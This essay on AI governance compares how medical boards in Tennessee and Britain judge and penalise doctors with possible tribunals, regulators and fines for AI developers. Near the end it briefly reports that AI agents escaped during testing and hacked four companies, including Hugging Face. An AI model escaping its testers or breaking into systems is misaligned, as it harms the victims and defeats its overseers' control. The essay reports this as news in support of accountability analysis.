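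A company can also relabel its work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so the company could count the same computing job as safety research or as product development. An auditor would have to take a random sample of jobs, read what each was for and interview the people who ran them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment, before METR reached any conclusion. Outsiders know about this only because METR was free to disclose it, and every audit contract should guarantee the same right.

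## Choosing who judges a breach and who supervises the judges

If an auditor finds that a company released a model before finishing the tests it had promised, somebody has to decide whether this broke the commitment, hear the company's excuses and choose a response. In American medicine, that job falls mostly to other doctors, joined by a few members from outside the profession. Britain did much the same until a series of scandals. It now sends serious cases to a separate tribunal, where doctors are usually in the minority.

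### Judgement by colleagues

Doctors hold most of the seats on Tennessee's medical board, as they do in nearly every state. When a doctor contests the charges, a small panel of board members decides what happened, whether it broke the law on medical practice and what the penalty should be. Researchers who read the board's public decisions from 2016 to 2020 found that it revoked the licence, temporarily or permanently, in only 33% of cases involving sexual misconduct. When it found that doctors had prescribed improperly, it let almost two thirds of them keep practising, during a five-year period in which more than 10,000 people in Tennessee died of drug overdoses.

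The board had already found misconduct in these cases, so a lack of proof can't explain the light penalties. Some of the offences may have been fairly minor, though, and the percentages don't show how a panel reasoned.

In 2014 Michael Lapaglia, a doctor, pleaded no contest to state charges of dealing prescription drugs and marijuana from his home. The medical board put him on probation and barred him from prescribing controlled drugs. While on probation he began selling prescriptions for drugs such as Valium for $300 in cash, using forms that another doctor had signed in advance. When the forms ran out, he forged the signature. He pleaded guilty to two federal felonies, and the board suspended his licence. At a hearing in July 2019, he asked for it back.

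Two of the three people on Lapaglia's panel were practising doctors. One of them, Stephen Loyd, led the discussion on his second day in the job, after a two-hour orientation. Nobody had given him a copy of the rules he was applying or told him which penalties he could choose. Loyd said he hoped he was "a good judge of a heart" and thought Lapaglia had a good one. The panel restored Lapaglia's licence with fewer restrictions than he had been under when he started selling the prescriptions.

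Professional sympathy is the obvious explanation, but the panel also knew very little about Lapaglia's past. Nobody told it that North Carolina's board had pursued him over an inappropriate relationship with a hospitalised 16-year-old, which his supervisors had reported, or that a federal appeals court had ruled that a search in which he paralysed a drug suspect for the police was unconstitutional. Both were in public records. The lawyer prosecuting the case hardly pressed him, and told the panel that he "did something that was dumb". Three outsiders with as little information might well have made the same mistake. Whoever judges a breach needs some distance from the accused, but also a prosecutor who argues the other side and a full account of the accused's past conduct.

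### Lay members on a board that doctors control

Nearly all American boards now include some lay members. *Public Members* (2002), an article in a journal for medical regulators, gives a good example of what they can add. A former president of Virginia's board described a hypothetical doctor who kept half of his patients' painkillers for himself and gave them the rest. He said similar cases had come up. The doctors on the board thought this was wrong but not terrible, since the patients had received some medication. The lay members imagined being the patient and were appalled.

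Even so, most observers quoted in the article thought that lay members and doctors usually voted the same way. They may agree about most cases. A lay member in New York gave another reason, the "suborning of the public member", by which she meant that people stop criticising colleagues they are about to have lunch with. Lay members were also outnumbered. In 2002 they held more than a third of the seats in only three states, and the Federation of State Medical Boards recommended giving them a quarter.

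Law and Hansen tested whether lay members made boards stricter. They collected data on 65 boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003, and compared each board with itself as its membership, staff and legal position changed. This removes the effect of permanent differences between states, such as an unusually old population of doctors. They also adjusted for nationwide changes in each year and for some changes within states, such as in income and the governor's party.

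The average board took about seven disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors, including minor ones. The table gives the estimated effect of four changes on that rate. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Change in the board | Extra actions a year per 1,000 doctors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The board becomes independent of other state bodies | 1.66 | 0.90 |
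| One more board member per 1,000 doctors | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| One more full-time employee per 1,000 doctors | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Lay share of seats rises by 10 percentage points | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Law and Hansen concluded that independence and resources led medical boards to discipline doctors more, but that lay membership did not. "Independent" here means that a board could discipline a doctor without consulting another part of the state government, whether or not it was independent of doctors. The finding counts against the assumption that politicians will make a professional board stricter.

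The evidence for the effects of independence and staff is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because both estimates fall just short of twice their standard errors. The estimate for independence also depends on the few boards whose status changed during the period. Neither independence nor staff had a clear effect on how many doctors lost their licences. Hiring more staff would also be an expensive way to increase discipline. In a state with 50,000 doctors, 50 more employees would produce about 14 more disciplinary actions a year, although they would presumably also do other work, such as issuing licences.

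The result for lay members is even less conclusive. They held 22% of seats on average. If the estimate also applied to larger changes, raising their share to half would add about 1.4 actions per 1,000 doctors, nearly as much as independence. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.7 to a rise of 4.4, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a large one.

A more basic problem is that no board in the data had a lay majority. If boards decide by simple majority, doctors who vote together always win, whether lay members hold a tenth of the seats or four tenths. Law and Hansen recognised this, but replied that, as they understood it, boards usually need near unanimity, so even a small minority can matter. That is a fair reply to the claim that lay members had no influence at all, but requiring near unanimity also lets a few doctors block a severe penalty, and adding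 lay members doesn't take that power away. The study therefore tested the effect of more lay members on boards that doctors controlled, and it can't show what lay control would do.

An earlier study covering 1960 to 1977, which Law and Hansen cite, did find that boards with more lay participation imposed more discipline. It didn't compare each board with itself over time, so states that were already strict may have been more likely to appoint lay members. Lay members might also have mattered more in those decades, when boards faced little scrutiny from anyone else.

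### Shipman and the end of doctors' control in Britain

The GMC had its first chance to act against Harold Shipman in 1976, when a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to feed his addiction to the painkiller pethidine. It sent him a warning letter and left him free to practise. Shipman became a popular family doctor near Manchester and murdered at least 215 patients, mostly with injections of diamorphine. The GMC struck him off only after a jury convicted him of 15 of the murders in January 2000.

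The fifth report of the Shipman Inquiry, led by the judge Janet Smith and published in December 2004, examined how Britain regulated doctors. It concluded that whenever the GMC had discretion, it had put fairness to the doctor ahead of protecting patients. In *Building on the GMC's achievements*, Catto (2005), then the GMC's president, rejected the view that Shipman was too unusual a case to teach general lessons. One lesson Catto listed was that some professionals were reluctant to admit even the possibility that a doctor was putting patients at serious risk.

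Smith formally recommended only that "elected medical members do not have an overall majority" on the council, according to the text that HPC (2005), the regulator of several other health professions, reproduced for its own council. The Independent went further, reporting that she had called for doctors to lose their majority and for more lay members.

The GMC then had 35 members: 19 doctors elected by other doctors, two appointed doctors and 14 lay people. Replacing two of the elected doctors with appointed ones would have satisfied Smith's recommendation, and doctors would still have held 21 of the 35 seats. The recommendation was therefore aimed at elections, which made most of the GMC's members dependent on the votes of the people they regulated. Smith also wanted a public appointments body to choose the appointed members through open competition.

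The government went further than the text required. Since 2009, doctors and lay people have held equal numbers of seats, and doctors no longer elect any of the members.

Smith's most important recommendation for judging breaches was that a body independent of the GMC should decide cases. At the time, the GMC wrote the rules, investigated doctors and ran the panels that judged them. The UK government accepted the recommendation in 2007, and Parliament created a new adjudicator the next year. A later government abolished it before it heard any cases, partly to save money.

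In the meantime the old panels continued. The Gosport Independent Panel, which examined deaths at a Hampshire hospital, points out that Smith was not alone in criticising the old panels' lack of independence. The GMC's chief executive defended them in 2011, writing that he did not choose their members and that they won their places in open competition. In 2012 the GMC set up the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which has run the hearings since.

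The tribunal service is less separate from the GMC than Smith had asked for. It is legally a GMC committee and the GMC pays for it, although it also reports to Parliament. But the GMC's investigators now have to persuade a panel that takes no direction from the GMC's management. The panel usually consists of a legally qualified chair, a doctor and another lay person.

Britain also changed how much proof a panel needs. The GMC had used the criminal standard, which requires a panel to be sure. If a panel had thought it about 70% likely that a doctor had assaulted a patient, the doctor would have gone on seeing patients. The civil standard requires only that an allegation be more likely true than not, and Smith thought it was right for a body whose job is protection. She left open whether the criminal standard should remain where the alleged misconduct was also a serious crime. The government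 decided that every health regulator should use the civil standard in all cases, and the GMC adopted it in 2008.

Britain's reforms would not have stopped Shipman in the 1990s, because nobody brought his killings before the GMC. A better panel could have restricted him in 1976, but after that the failure was in detecting his crimes. The reforms are a model for judging known breaches, but they do much less to uncover hidden ones.

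### Whether the British tribunal is stricter

On paper, the two systems differ in several ways besides the number of doctors on the panel.

| | Tennessee's medical board | British tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A panel of board members, mostly doctors | Usually a lawyer, a doctor and another lay person |
| Preparation | Two hours, for one of Lapaglia's judges | Several days of training, then a yearly training day |
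| Rules on penalties | Very broad discretion | Detailed public guidance; a court can overturn a decision that ignores it |
| Negotiated settlement | Common | Not available once a case reaches the tribunal |
| Past misconduct | The panel may never hear of it | The panel considers it after deciding the facts |

The case of Katie McAllister, a doctor in Scotland, illustrates the last row. In 2015 she gave a friend an opioid and a sedative to calm her before a tattoo, and the friend died that evening. A jury acquitted McAllister of homicide but convicted her of drug offences. A tribunal at first only suspended her, because it believed her account of how she came to have another sedative at home. The GMC then found evidence that she had taken vials of that sedative from work more than once, and brought the case back. A second tribunal struck her off in 2020, after deciding first what had happened,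 then whether she was fit to practise, and only then what to do about it.

The researchers who studied Tennessee also read British decisions from 2019 and 2020 to see whether this case was typical. They counted a penalty as severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, at least for a time. They found severe penalties in 88% of the 218 British cases and 56% of the 264 Tennessee cases. The figures were 89% and 63% for fraud, and 95% and 67% for sexual misconduct. (The 33% given earlier for sexual misconduct counts only revocations. The 67% also includes suspensions, retirements and surrendered licences, which makes it comparable with the British figure.) Britain was no harsher on doctors' own misuse of drugs or alcohol, but there were only 15 such cases.

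The gap is too big to be chance, but the tribunal may not be the cause. British investigators can close a weak case, issue a warning or agree on conditions with the doctor, and they send only the serious cases to the tribunal. Tennessee's figures include every case that ended in public discipline. The tribunal could therefore impose severe penalties in a larger share of its cases even if it were no stricter than Tennessee.

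In 2018, Tennessee took serious action against more than twice as large a share of its doctors as Britain did. The researchers suspect that Tennessee had more misconduct, since American doctors can make money by selling prescriptions and British cases of improper prescribing were very rare. They may be right, but nobody knows the true rate of misconduct in either place. It is just as possible that Tennessee punishes more doctors, for lesser offences, and that Britain prosecutes too few.

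Even if the tribunal is stricter, the lay majority may not be the reason. Doctors were in the majority on three of the six panels that sat at various stages of McAllister's case. All six had training, written guidance and, by the end, a thorough file. A country that copied only the composition of the panels might not get stricter decisions.

### Who can object to a lenient decision

An American doctor disciplined by a medical board can appeal to a court, which may strike down the penalty but cannot increase it. Patients usually have no equivalent right, so a board risks an expensive defeat in court only when it is severe. A former president of the Texas board gave fear of an appeal as one reason for letting a neurologist keep his licence after a report of sexual misconduct.

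In Britain, an official body called the Professional Standards Authority reviews the tribunal's decisions and can ask the High Court to overturn any it thinks too lenient. Smith wanted the law to state clearly that the Authority's predecessor could challenge acquittals as well as light penalties, but the government replied that the Court of Appeal had already settled the point. It is hard to tell how much stricter the Authority's power to appeal has made the tribunal, because Britain changed many other things in the same years. But it clearly gives panels a better incentive, since they now have to be able to defend lenient decisions as well as harsh ones.

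Appeals against lenient rulings can go too far, as the GMC's appeal did in the Bawa-Garba case. A body that investigated and prosecuted a doctor will find it hard to accept losing, so the right to appeal is safer with a supervisor that took no part in the case.

The United States came to supervision differently, through competition law. Practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. When beauty salons and shops began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, the board told them to stop in at least 47 letters. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as dentists suppressing their competitors. The board argued that, as a state agency, it was exempt from competition law.

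In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. A regulatory body controlled by people active in the market it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market. A power to intervene that the state never uses does not satisfy the test.

The ruling guards against only one of the two ways a profession can misuse its power. A board now risks a lawsuit if it drives out a cheaper competitor, but usually not if it gives a dangerous colleague a third chance, because leniency towards a competitor does not restrict competition.

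### Money and political pressure

Licence fees pay for most American boards, and the doctors on the boards have an interest in keeping the fees low. An underfunded board can only react to complaints, and has to settle cases it can't afford to contest. States make this worse when they keep part of the fees, as Georgia does. In Law and Hansen's data, the number of boards whose revenue the state taxed rose from 13 in 1993 to 22 in 2003, while the number receiving state money fell from 19 to 11. Neither change had a clear effect on discipline. Presumably the amount a board can spend matters more than where the money comes from.

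A legislature can also threaten a board's existence. In 2021 Tennessee's board warned doctors that they could be disciplined for spreading misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. A leader of the legislative committee overseeing such boards threatened to dissolve it, and the board voted to take the warning off its website. Saver's count of six cases suggests that boards were already reluctant to punish misinformation, but this one gave in over a statement of policy alone. The legislature could have used the same power to ask why the board had given Lapaglia his licence back.

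Politicians who oversee a medical board may care about dangerous doctors, but they also hear from the doctors, who vote, donate and organise. This is the practical argument for the independence that Law and Hansen measured.

According to Management in Practice's *BMA warns new regulations may "muzzle" doctors guarding patients' interests* (2007), the British Medical Association (BMA) had a similar worry about an appointed regulator under government control. The state already employed most doctors through the National Health Service, and if it also controlled their regulator, a doctor who criticised the government might have nowhere else to work. The BMA was defending its members' power, so its warning deserves some scepticism. Even so, a government should not choose the judges in cases where it has a stake, at least not without rules on how it chooses them and when it can dismiss them.

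### A panel run by AI companies

The quickest way to get a judge for AI commitments would be for the six signatories of the White House Accord to set up a joint panel. They could do this without waiting for Congress, and their staff understand the technology better than almost anyone else. The accord mentions board oversight, which keeps the judgement inside each company, so a joint panel would be some improvement.

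If AI companies judged one another, they would repeat the weaknesses of a board that doctors control, in a worse form, because the judges would all be direct competitors of the accused. That is seldom true of a surgeon's judges. Each company would have a reason to be lenient, since it might be accused next. But if the accused were a company that its competitors wanted to slow down, they would have a reason to be harsh.

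This creates a serious antitrust risk. Suppose five of the companies voted that the sixth must delay a new model by three months. They might be right about the danger, but they would also have agreed to keep a competitor's product off the market while they kept selling their own. The delayed company could sue, as Timothy Patrick did after his competitors reviewed his surgery. Delaying one of six frontier developers would also affect the whole market, while suspending one dentist among thousands barely affects the supply of dentistry.

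The companies could not rely on good intentions as a defence. An American engineers' society once defended a rule in its code of ethics that forbade members to bid against each other on price, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, unsafe structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous to allow. A court might be more willing to accept a narrow rule against releasing models that fail a safety test, but relying on that would be a legal risk for the companies. The dental board could at least try to claim an exemption, while a private panel would have none to claim. Congress could grant one, and should then attach the condition that the Supreme Court set for the dentists, a public supervisor who reviews the substance of each decision and can overturn it.

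The history of research ethics gives another reason for caution. Most American research on human beings needs approval from an ethics committee. *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), by the historian Laura Stark, traces these committees to a research hospital that the National Institutes of Health opened in 1953, where groups of the institution's own experts reviewed risky studies. In Stark's account, this arrangement helped protect the institution and allowed research to go ahead. When scandals and lawsuits threatened in the 1960s, the government extended the model to the universities and hospitals it funded, which moved much of the responsibility onto them.

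Expert review of this kind could go badly wrong. In 1969 a government panel made up almost entirely of doctors reviewed the Tuskegee study and let it continue. The study ended three years later, after a newspaper story. Stark's history is about approving future work, not judging past breaches, and many ethics committees have surely prevented harm. But it gives good reason to ask whom a committee protects. Panel approval gives a company a useful defence if a release goes wrong, even if the panel never refuses anything.

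### Who could judge an AI developer

A public tribunal modelled on Britain's medical tribunals would have a lawyer as chair, one technical expert and one lay member. It could decide by majority, so that one member could not block a finding, and publish any dissent, so that disagreement would not be hidden.

Judging many breaches doesn't require knowing how to train a model, though companies will object that two of the three judges can't do so. For example, checking whether the head of trust and safety signed an approval before a release means looking at a document and its date, which a lawyer does better than an engineer. Much medical discipline doesn't require technical expertise either, since nobody needs a medical degree to see that a doctor shouldn't sell prescriptions.

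Other cases depend on technical judgement, such as whether a company's tests gave it good reason to think a model would not help someone make a biological weapon. The panel would then need expert witnesses from both sides, but so would a panel of engineers, because someone who designs training data may know little about biological weapons. In *Public Members*, the chairman of Connecticut's board, a pathologist, admits that he has the same problem with neurosurgery. He also thinks that having to explain a case to an intelligent outsider improves a board's reasoning. It would also be useful to learn that a company can't explain to such a person why a release was safe.

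Finding the technical member would be the hardest part, since many candidates would have conflicts like that of the METR evaluator who received a job offer from Anthropic. An expert from a competing company would have a conflict too, since they could profit from a harsh ruling. Rules could exclude anyone who holds shares in a frontier developer or has worked for one in the past two years, and bar members from taking such a job for two years afterwards. Members would need a salary that compensates for these restrictions. The two-year periods are only a guess at a reasonable balance, but longer ones would leave hardly anyone to appoint. Academics and people who have investigated failures in aviation or computer security could make up some of the shortage.

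Lay members can have conflicts too, and they may come to identify with the people they judge. The risk is greatest on a permanent board whose members meet the same few companies every month. Having someone outside the industry draw a new panel from a pool for each case would reduce this risk. But there would be few cases, so members of a dedicated AI tribunal might wait a year for their first case and forget their training. It would be cheaper to add AI cases to an existing tribunal that handles complicated disputes and appoint technical members for those cases.

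Whoever investigates an alleged breach should not also judge it. If a government agency blocks a model, as Amodei's proposal would allow, the developer should be able to challenge the decision before a tribunal that the agency does not run. The agency should have to prove its case on the civil standard, which is that something is more likely than not. If the tribunal had to be sure that a model was dangerous, it would have to allow the release of one it thought 70% likely to be dangerous. Medical hearings can take years, which would be too slow here, so the tribunal would also need the power to suspend a release within days and hold the full hearing afterwards. British tribunals can already do this with doctors, and used an interim order to stop McAllister from working soon after her friend's death.

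A tribunal that judges AI developers will probably face stronger political pressure than any medical board does. A national government may buy models for its own agencies and want its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, and its leaders may receive campaign money from those companies' executives. It could press the tribunal to spare a favoured company or to punish one that had criticised it. Fixed terms, published reasons for every decision and a power of appointment divided between several bodies would help. But in recent years the US Supreme Court has given presidents more freedom to dismiss the heads of agencies, so a fixed term may protect members of a federal body less than it appears to.

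A levy on frontier developers should fund the tribunal, under a formula that neither the companies nor the tribunal can change. Because so few companies would pay the levy, one developer might supply a third of the budget, and its departure or collapse would severely weaken the tribunal. The tribunal therefore needs a reserve that covers at least the cases already under way.

Finally, a separate supervisor should be able to appeal when the tribunal or the investigators are too lenient with a company. It would need access to closed files as well as published rulings, because the most lenient decision is not to bring a case. The same body could keep the list of flagged breaches. It should not be able to start prosecutions, because it would then be reviewing its own work.

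## Setting penalties and keeping records of past breaches

A tribunal that finds a breach has to choose a penalty, and somebody has to record it so that future tribunals, employers and customers can look it up. American medical boards do both badly. They have let many doctors return to work after serious misconduct, and about half of the boards have not used a cheap service that would alert them when one of their doctors gets into trouble elsewhere.

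### What each penalty is for

The mildest penalty is a private letter, which patients never see and which leaves the doctor free to work. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024), the study that compared Tennessee's board with the British tribunal, cites a Georgia audit that found eight private actions for every public one. It also sets out when each public penalty makes sense.

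| Penalty | Effect on the doctor's work | When it can protect patients |
|---|---|---|
| Private letter | None | The lapse was minor and the doctor is likely to correct it |
| Public reprimand | None, but patients can find out | The doctor is fit to practise now, without limits |
| Probation | Continues under conditions, such as supervision | The doctor is safe while the conditions hold, and somebody checks that they do |
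| Suspension | Stops for a time | The doctor is unsafe now, but training or treatment could change that |
| Revocation | Stops, though many American doctors can reapply | Nobody can reasonably expect to trust the doctor again |

Allensworth and Gallagher would give second chances mainly where the misconduct has a treatable cause, and would almost never give a third. A surgeon with outdated technique can learn, and a doctor who drinks can stop. But a training course is unlikely to change a doctor who uses the licence to sell prescriptions or trade drugs for sex.

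This rule is sensible, but it only works if the board can tell whether a problem caused the misconduct or is only an excuse for it. Michael Lapaglia, the Tennessee doctor who sold prescriptions while on probation, really was addicted to sedatives, and the panel treated the addiction as an explanation for the dealing. Boards also know little about whether their remedies work. *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* (2022), an article about one provider's remedial courses for doctors, acknowledges that it is hard to measure whether such courses prevent reoffending.

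### Doctors who kept their licences

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution analysed more than 100,000 disciplinary orders that medical boards had issued since 1999. It identified more than 2,400 doctors with sexual violations involving patients, and half of them still had active licences, according to CBS News' *Sexual abuse by doctors sometimes goes unpunished*. The newspaper later looked at 450 cases from 2016 and 2017 that had come before regulators or courts, and found that the doctors were still licensed in nearly half.

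An active licence can carry restrictions, so some of these doctors may have been working under supervision or barred from treating women. Boards did not necessarily take away the other half's licences, since some of those doctors had presumably retired or died. The count also leaves out doctors whom nobody reported and orders that boards never posted, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How many doctors sexually abuse patients?* points out. Even so, it is hard to justify letting so many of these doctors keep a licence, because a patient alone with a doctor depends on the doctor's good faith.

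NPDB records show the same reluctance to end a career. AbuDagga and colleagues found that 16.2% of boards' reports on sexual misconduct between 2003 and 2013 included a revocation and 22.9% a suspension, compared with 7.6% and 16.0% of reports on other offences. Boards therefore treated sexual misconduct as worse, but about five in six reports on it included no revocation. A doctor can have several reports, so a few of the doctors whose reports included no revocation may have lost their licences later.

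### Doctors who offend again

Grant and Alfred published a national study of repeat discipline in 2007. According to Allensworth and Gallagher, it found that doctors who had returned to practice after a moderate or severe penalty were more than 20 times as likely to be disciplined as doctors with no disciplinary history. McIntosh and colleagues cite the same study as finding that about 20% of doctors who receive severe penalties are repeat offenders. California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses* notes that the study also found wide variation in how severely boards punished similar violations.

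The twentyfold difference is relative to a low base rate, since boards discipline only about 0.5% of doctors in a year. Most of the penalised doctors were not caught reoffending. The comparison also can't show whether harsher penalties would have worked better, because the two groups differed before any board acted. Researchers would have to compare similar offenders who received different penalties to find out. But the study does show that past discipline is a strong warning sign, which is reason enough to keep good records.

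Part of the difference also arises because only a doctor already under an order can be punished for breaking one. Washington's medical commission reviewed 975 practitioners it had disciplined between 2008 and 2020 and found that it had disciplined 66 of them (6.8%) again. According to *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022), 48% of the repeat discipline was for failing to comply with an earlier order. The 6.8% rate is lower than the national study's, probably because Washington counted milder penalties and people disciplined near the end of the period had little time to reoffend.

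Washington took an average of 565 days from receiving a new complaint to imposing the second penalty, which is slow for someone the commission already had reason to watch. In 2017 it began assigning each disciplined practitioner a compliance officer, who explains the order and checks in regularly. The study gives no before-and-after figures for this programme, but the idea is a good one because a condition that nobody checks protects patients only if the doctor chooses to obey it.

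### Boards that don't ask

A doctor's history can affect a penalty only if the medical board knows about it. McIntosh and colleagues report that, depending on the violation, 20% to 39% of doctors investigated for severe wrongdoing later resumed practice, and that some moved to another state first.

The NPDB charges $2.50 per doctor a year to alert a board within 24 hours of receiving a new report on that doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards already tells boards about each other's sanctions, but the NPDB's alerts also cover hospital restrictions and malpractice payments. In 2023, 32 boards had no doctors enrolled, according to Oshel and Steinbrook, although one of their footnotes dates the figures to 2022. Seven of those boards had not looked up any names either. Another six boards had enrolled fewer than ten doctors.

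Enrolling every American medical licence would cost about $3.9 million a year, so price is a weak reason for boards not to do it. A stronger reason is that they may lack the staff to follow up the alerts. Boards that enrolled could also face difficult questions later if they ignored an alert, because they could no longer say they didn't know.

Oshel and Steinbrook write that the few boards that enrolled nearly all their doctors were, except for Wyoming's, among the 20 strictest. Their own ranking contradicts this, since it puts Massachusetts 38th and Wyoming 13th. The service removes one reason for being lenient, but it evidently doesn't make a board strict. New Jersey and Texas now require their boards to query the NPDB or enrol all their doctors, and Oshel and Steinbrook want Congress to require every board to do so.

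The alerts cover only what insurers and hospitals report. If a patient sues both a surgeon and the hospital that employs the surgeon, the parties can drop the surgeon's name before they settle. The hospital then pays in its own name, and the payment stays off the surgeon's record. This "corporate shield" matters more than it used to because most American doctors now work for hospitals or other large organisations. Insurers also don't have to report a payment unless the patient demanded money in writing, and some discourage patients from doing so.

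### Whether patients should see the record

Patients can look up many board sanctions on a website run by the Federation of State Medical Boards, but they can't see a doctor's entries in the NPDB. Those entries include hospital restrictions that no board followed up, which a patient choosing a surgeon would want to know about. Other doctors can't see them either, so they may refer patients to someone whom a hospital has found dangerous. Oshel and Steinbrook add that boards would query the NPDB more often if patients and legislators could see what the boards had missed. Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote the 1986 Act that created the NPDB, also supports opening it, at least for proven and flagrant abuses.

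The American Medical Association has opposed public access since before the Act passed, and in 1993 it called for Congress to abolish the NPDB. It has an obvious interest in protecting its members, but there are better reasons to oppose public access. A malpractice payment doesn't prove negligence, and a surgeon who takes the hardest cases may have more payments than a mediocre colleague who avoids them. Publishing payments could make surgeons turn those cases away. Hospitals already avoid reporting doctors, and they might report even fewer if every report could end a career.

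The second argument worries me more, because the record is of little use if hospitals stop contributing to it. But that argument applies to reports that depend on a hospital's cooperation, and much less to a board's final decision. The first argument is a reason to publish payments with some context. Massachusetts has done this since 1996, in public profiles that compare a doctor's payments with those of others in the same specialty. I would be more cautious about publishing an unfinished investigation, which can ruin an innocent doctor.

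### Who can penalise an AI developer now

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against AI developers for breaking some of their promises, although no American agency exists specifically to enforce them. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company meant to lie. A public promise can therefore create liability even if no law required the company to make it.

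The best precedent is the FTC's case against Facebook. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of breaking its own privacy promises, and Facebook accepted an order without paying a fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating that order. This resembles probation for a doctor. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can impose conditions and then seek large penalties if the company breaks them. The process was slow, though, taking nearly eight years.

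The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The companies had signed the White House accord on self-regulation the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The FTC also planned to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

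On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told its customers with what it did. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

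Many safety commitments would still fall outside this power. A customer who buys an AI system to write emails may not care whether the developer shared information about risks with its rivals, so a false promise to do so might not count as deceptive. Vague promises are also hard to call false. And deception law on its own gives companies a reason to promise nothing, since a company that makes no promises can't break one.

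Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines, without having to show that anyone was misled. It is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked four companies, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Formal investigations could begin in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

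These incidents would be the first serious test of the Commission's new powers, and the Commission may not win. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches. The agents escaped during testing, and the Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market. If that exemption covers these incidents, the Commission could not penalise a developer for a dangerous experiment, only for a dangerous product.

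American state attorneys general have a third route, because states have their own laws against deceptive practices. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures and its products' risks. The case was practical to bring because the company had published a number that someone could check.

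### A model card 22 days late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report with each significant new release. It said that this release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But within days it had opened the model to everyone who used its Gemini app.

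The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller report later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. No regulator ruled on the accusation, and Google received no penalty.

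Google's defence was weak, because a model open to the public can do harm whatever the company calls it. But the White House text didn't define a release or set a deadline for the report, so a breach would still have been open to dispute before a tribunal. A deception case would also have been difficult, because few people choose a chatbot based on its model card. Public criticism may have made Google publish sooner, but it could not establish whether the company had broken its promise.

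California's SB 53 would now make the case easier. A large developer must publish its report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, so publishing 22 days late would clearly be a violation. Google could still argue that it had released the model mainly for evaluation, which the law does not treat as deployment, but that would be hard to maintain for a model in a consumer app. If Google lost, it could have to pay up to $1 million. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about that much every minute and a half in 2024, when its revenue was about $350 billion.

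### Whether a fine would deter anyone

A simple calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much the size of a fine matters. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion can make an extra $100 million by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests it promised. Suppose also that insiders report 67% of the breaches they know about, the share of American doctors who said they had reported a dangerous colleague. Finally, suppose the regulator acts on 51.8% of reports, the share of hospital-restricted doctors who had ever faced action by a medical board.

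The chance of a penalty is then 0.67 × 0.518, or about 35%. Multiplying this by the fine gives the expected cost of the breach, which is about $0.35 million for a fine of $1 million and about $208 million for a fine of $600 million (3% of turnover). A company that cared only about money would release the model early under the first fine and wait under the second. The fine would have to exceed about $288 million, or 1.4% of turnover, to deter such a company at this chance of a penalty.

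| Chance of a penalty | Expected cost, $1 million fine | Expected cost, $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $600 million |
| 35% | $0.35 million | $208 million |
| 17% | $0.17 million | $104 million |
| 10% | $0.1 million | $60 million |

The medical rates could easily be wrong for AI. The 67% covers only problems that a colleague knew about. If insiders noticed only half of all breaches, the chance of a penalty would fall to 17%, and the expected cost of even the larger fine would barely exceed the gain. The 51.8% comes from doctors whom a hospital had already investigated and restricted, so a regulator might act on a far smaller share of tips from engineers. That figure also includes reprimands, whereas the calculation assumes the maximum fine every time. If the average fine were a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost under the larger fine would be only $21 million.

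Other differences have the opposite effect. Several engineers may know about the same breach. If three of them each had a 67% chance of reporting it and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 96%. In practice they share a manager and the same fears, so the true figure would be lower. A developer may also lose customers or face lawsuits, which the calculation leaves out.

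The result for the smaller fine doesn't depend on medicine. If early release is worth $100 million, a $1 million fine won't deter it even when the company is certain to pay, so better detection can't make up for the small fine. SB 53 sets its maximum fine per violation, and a prosecutor might find several violations in one release, but it would take about a hundred to match the gain.

### Penalties short of suspension

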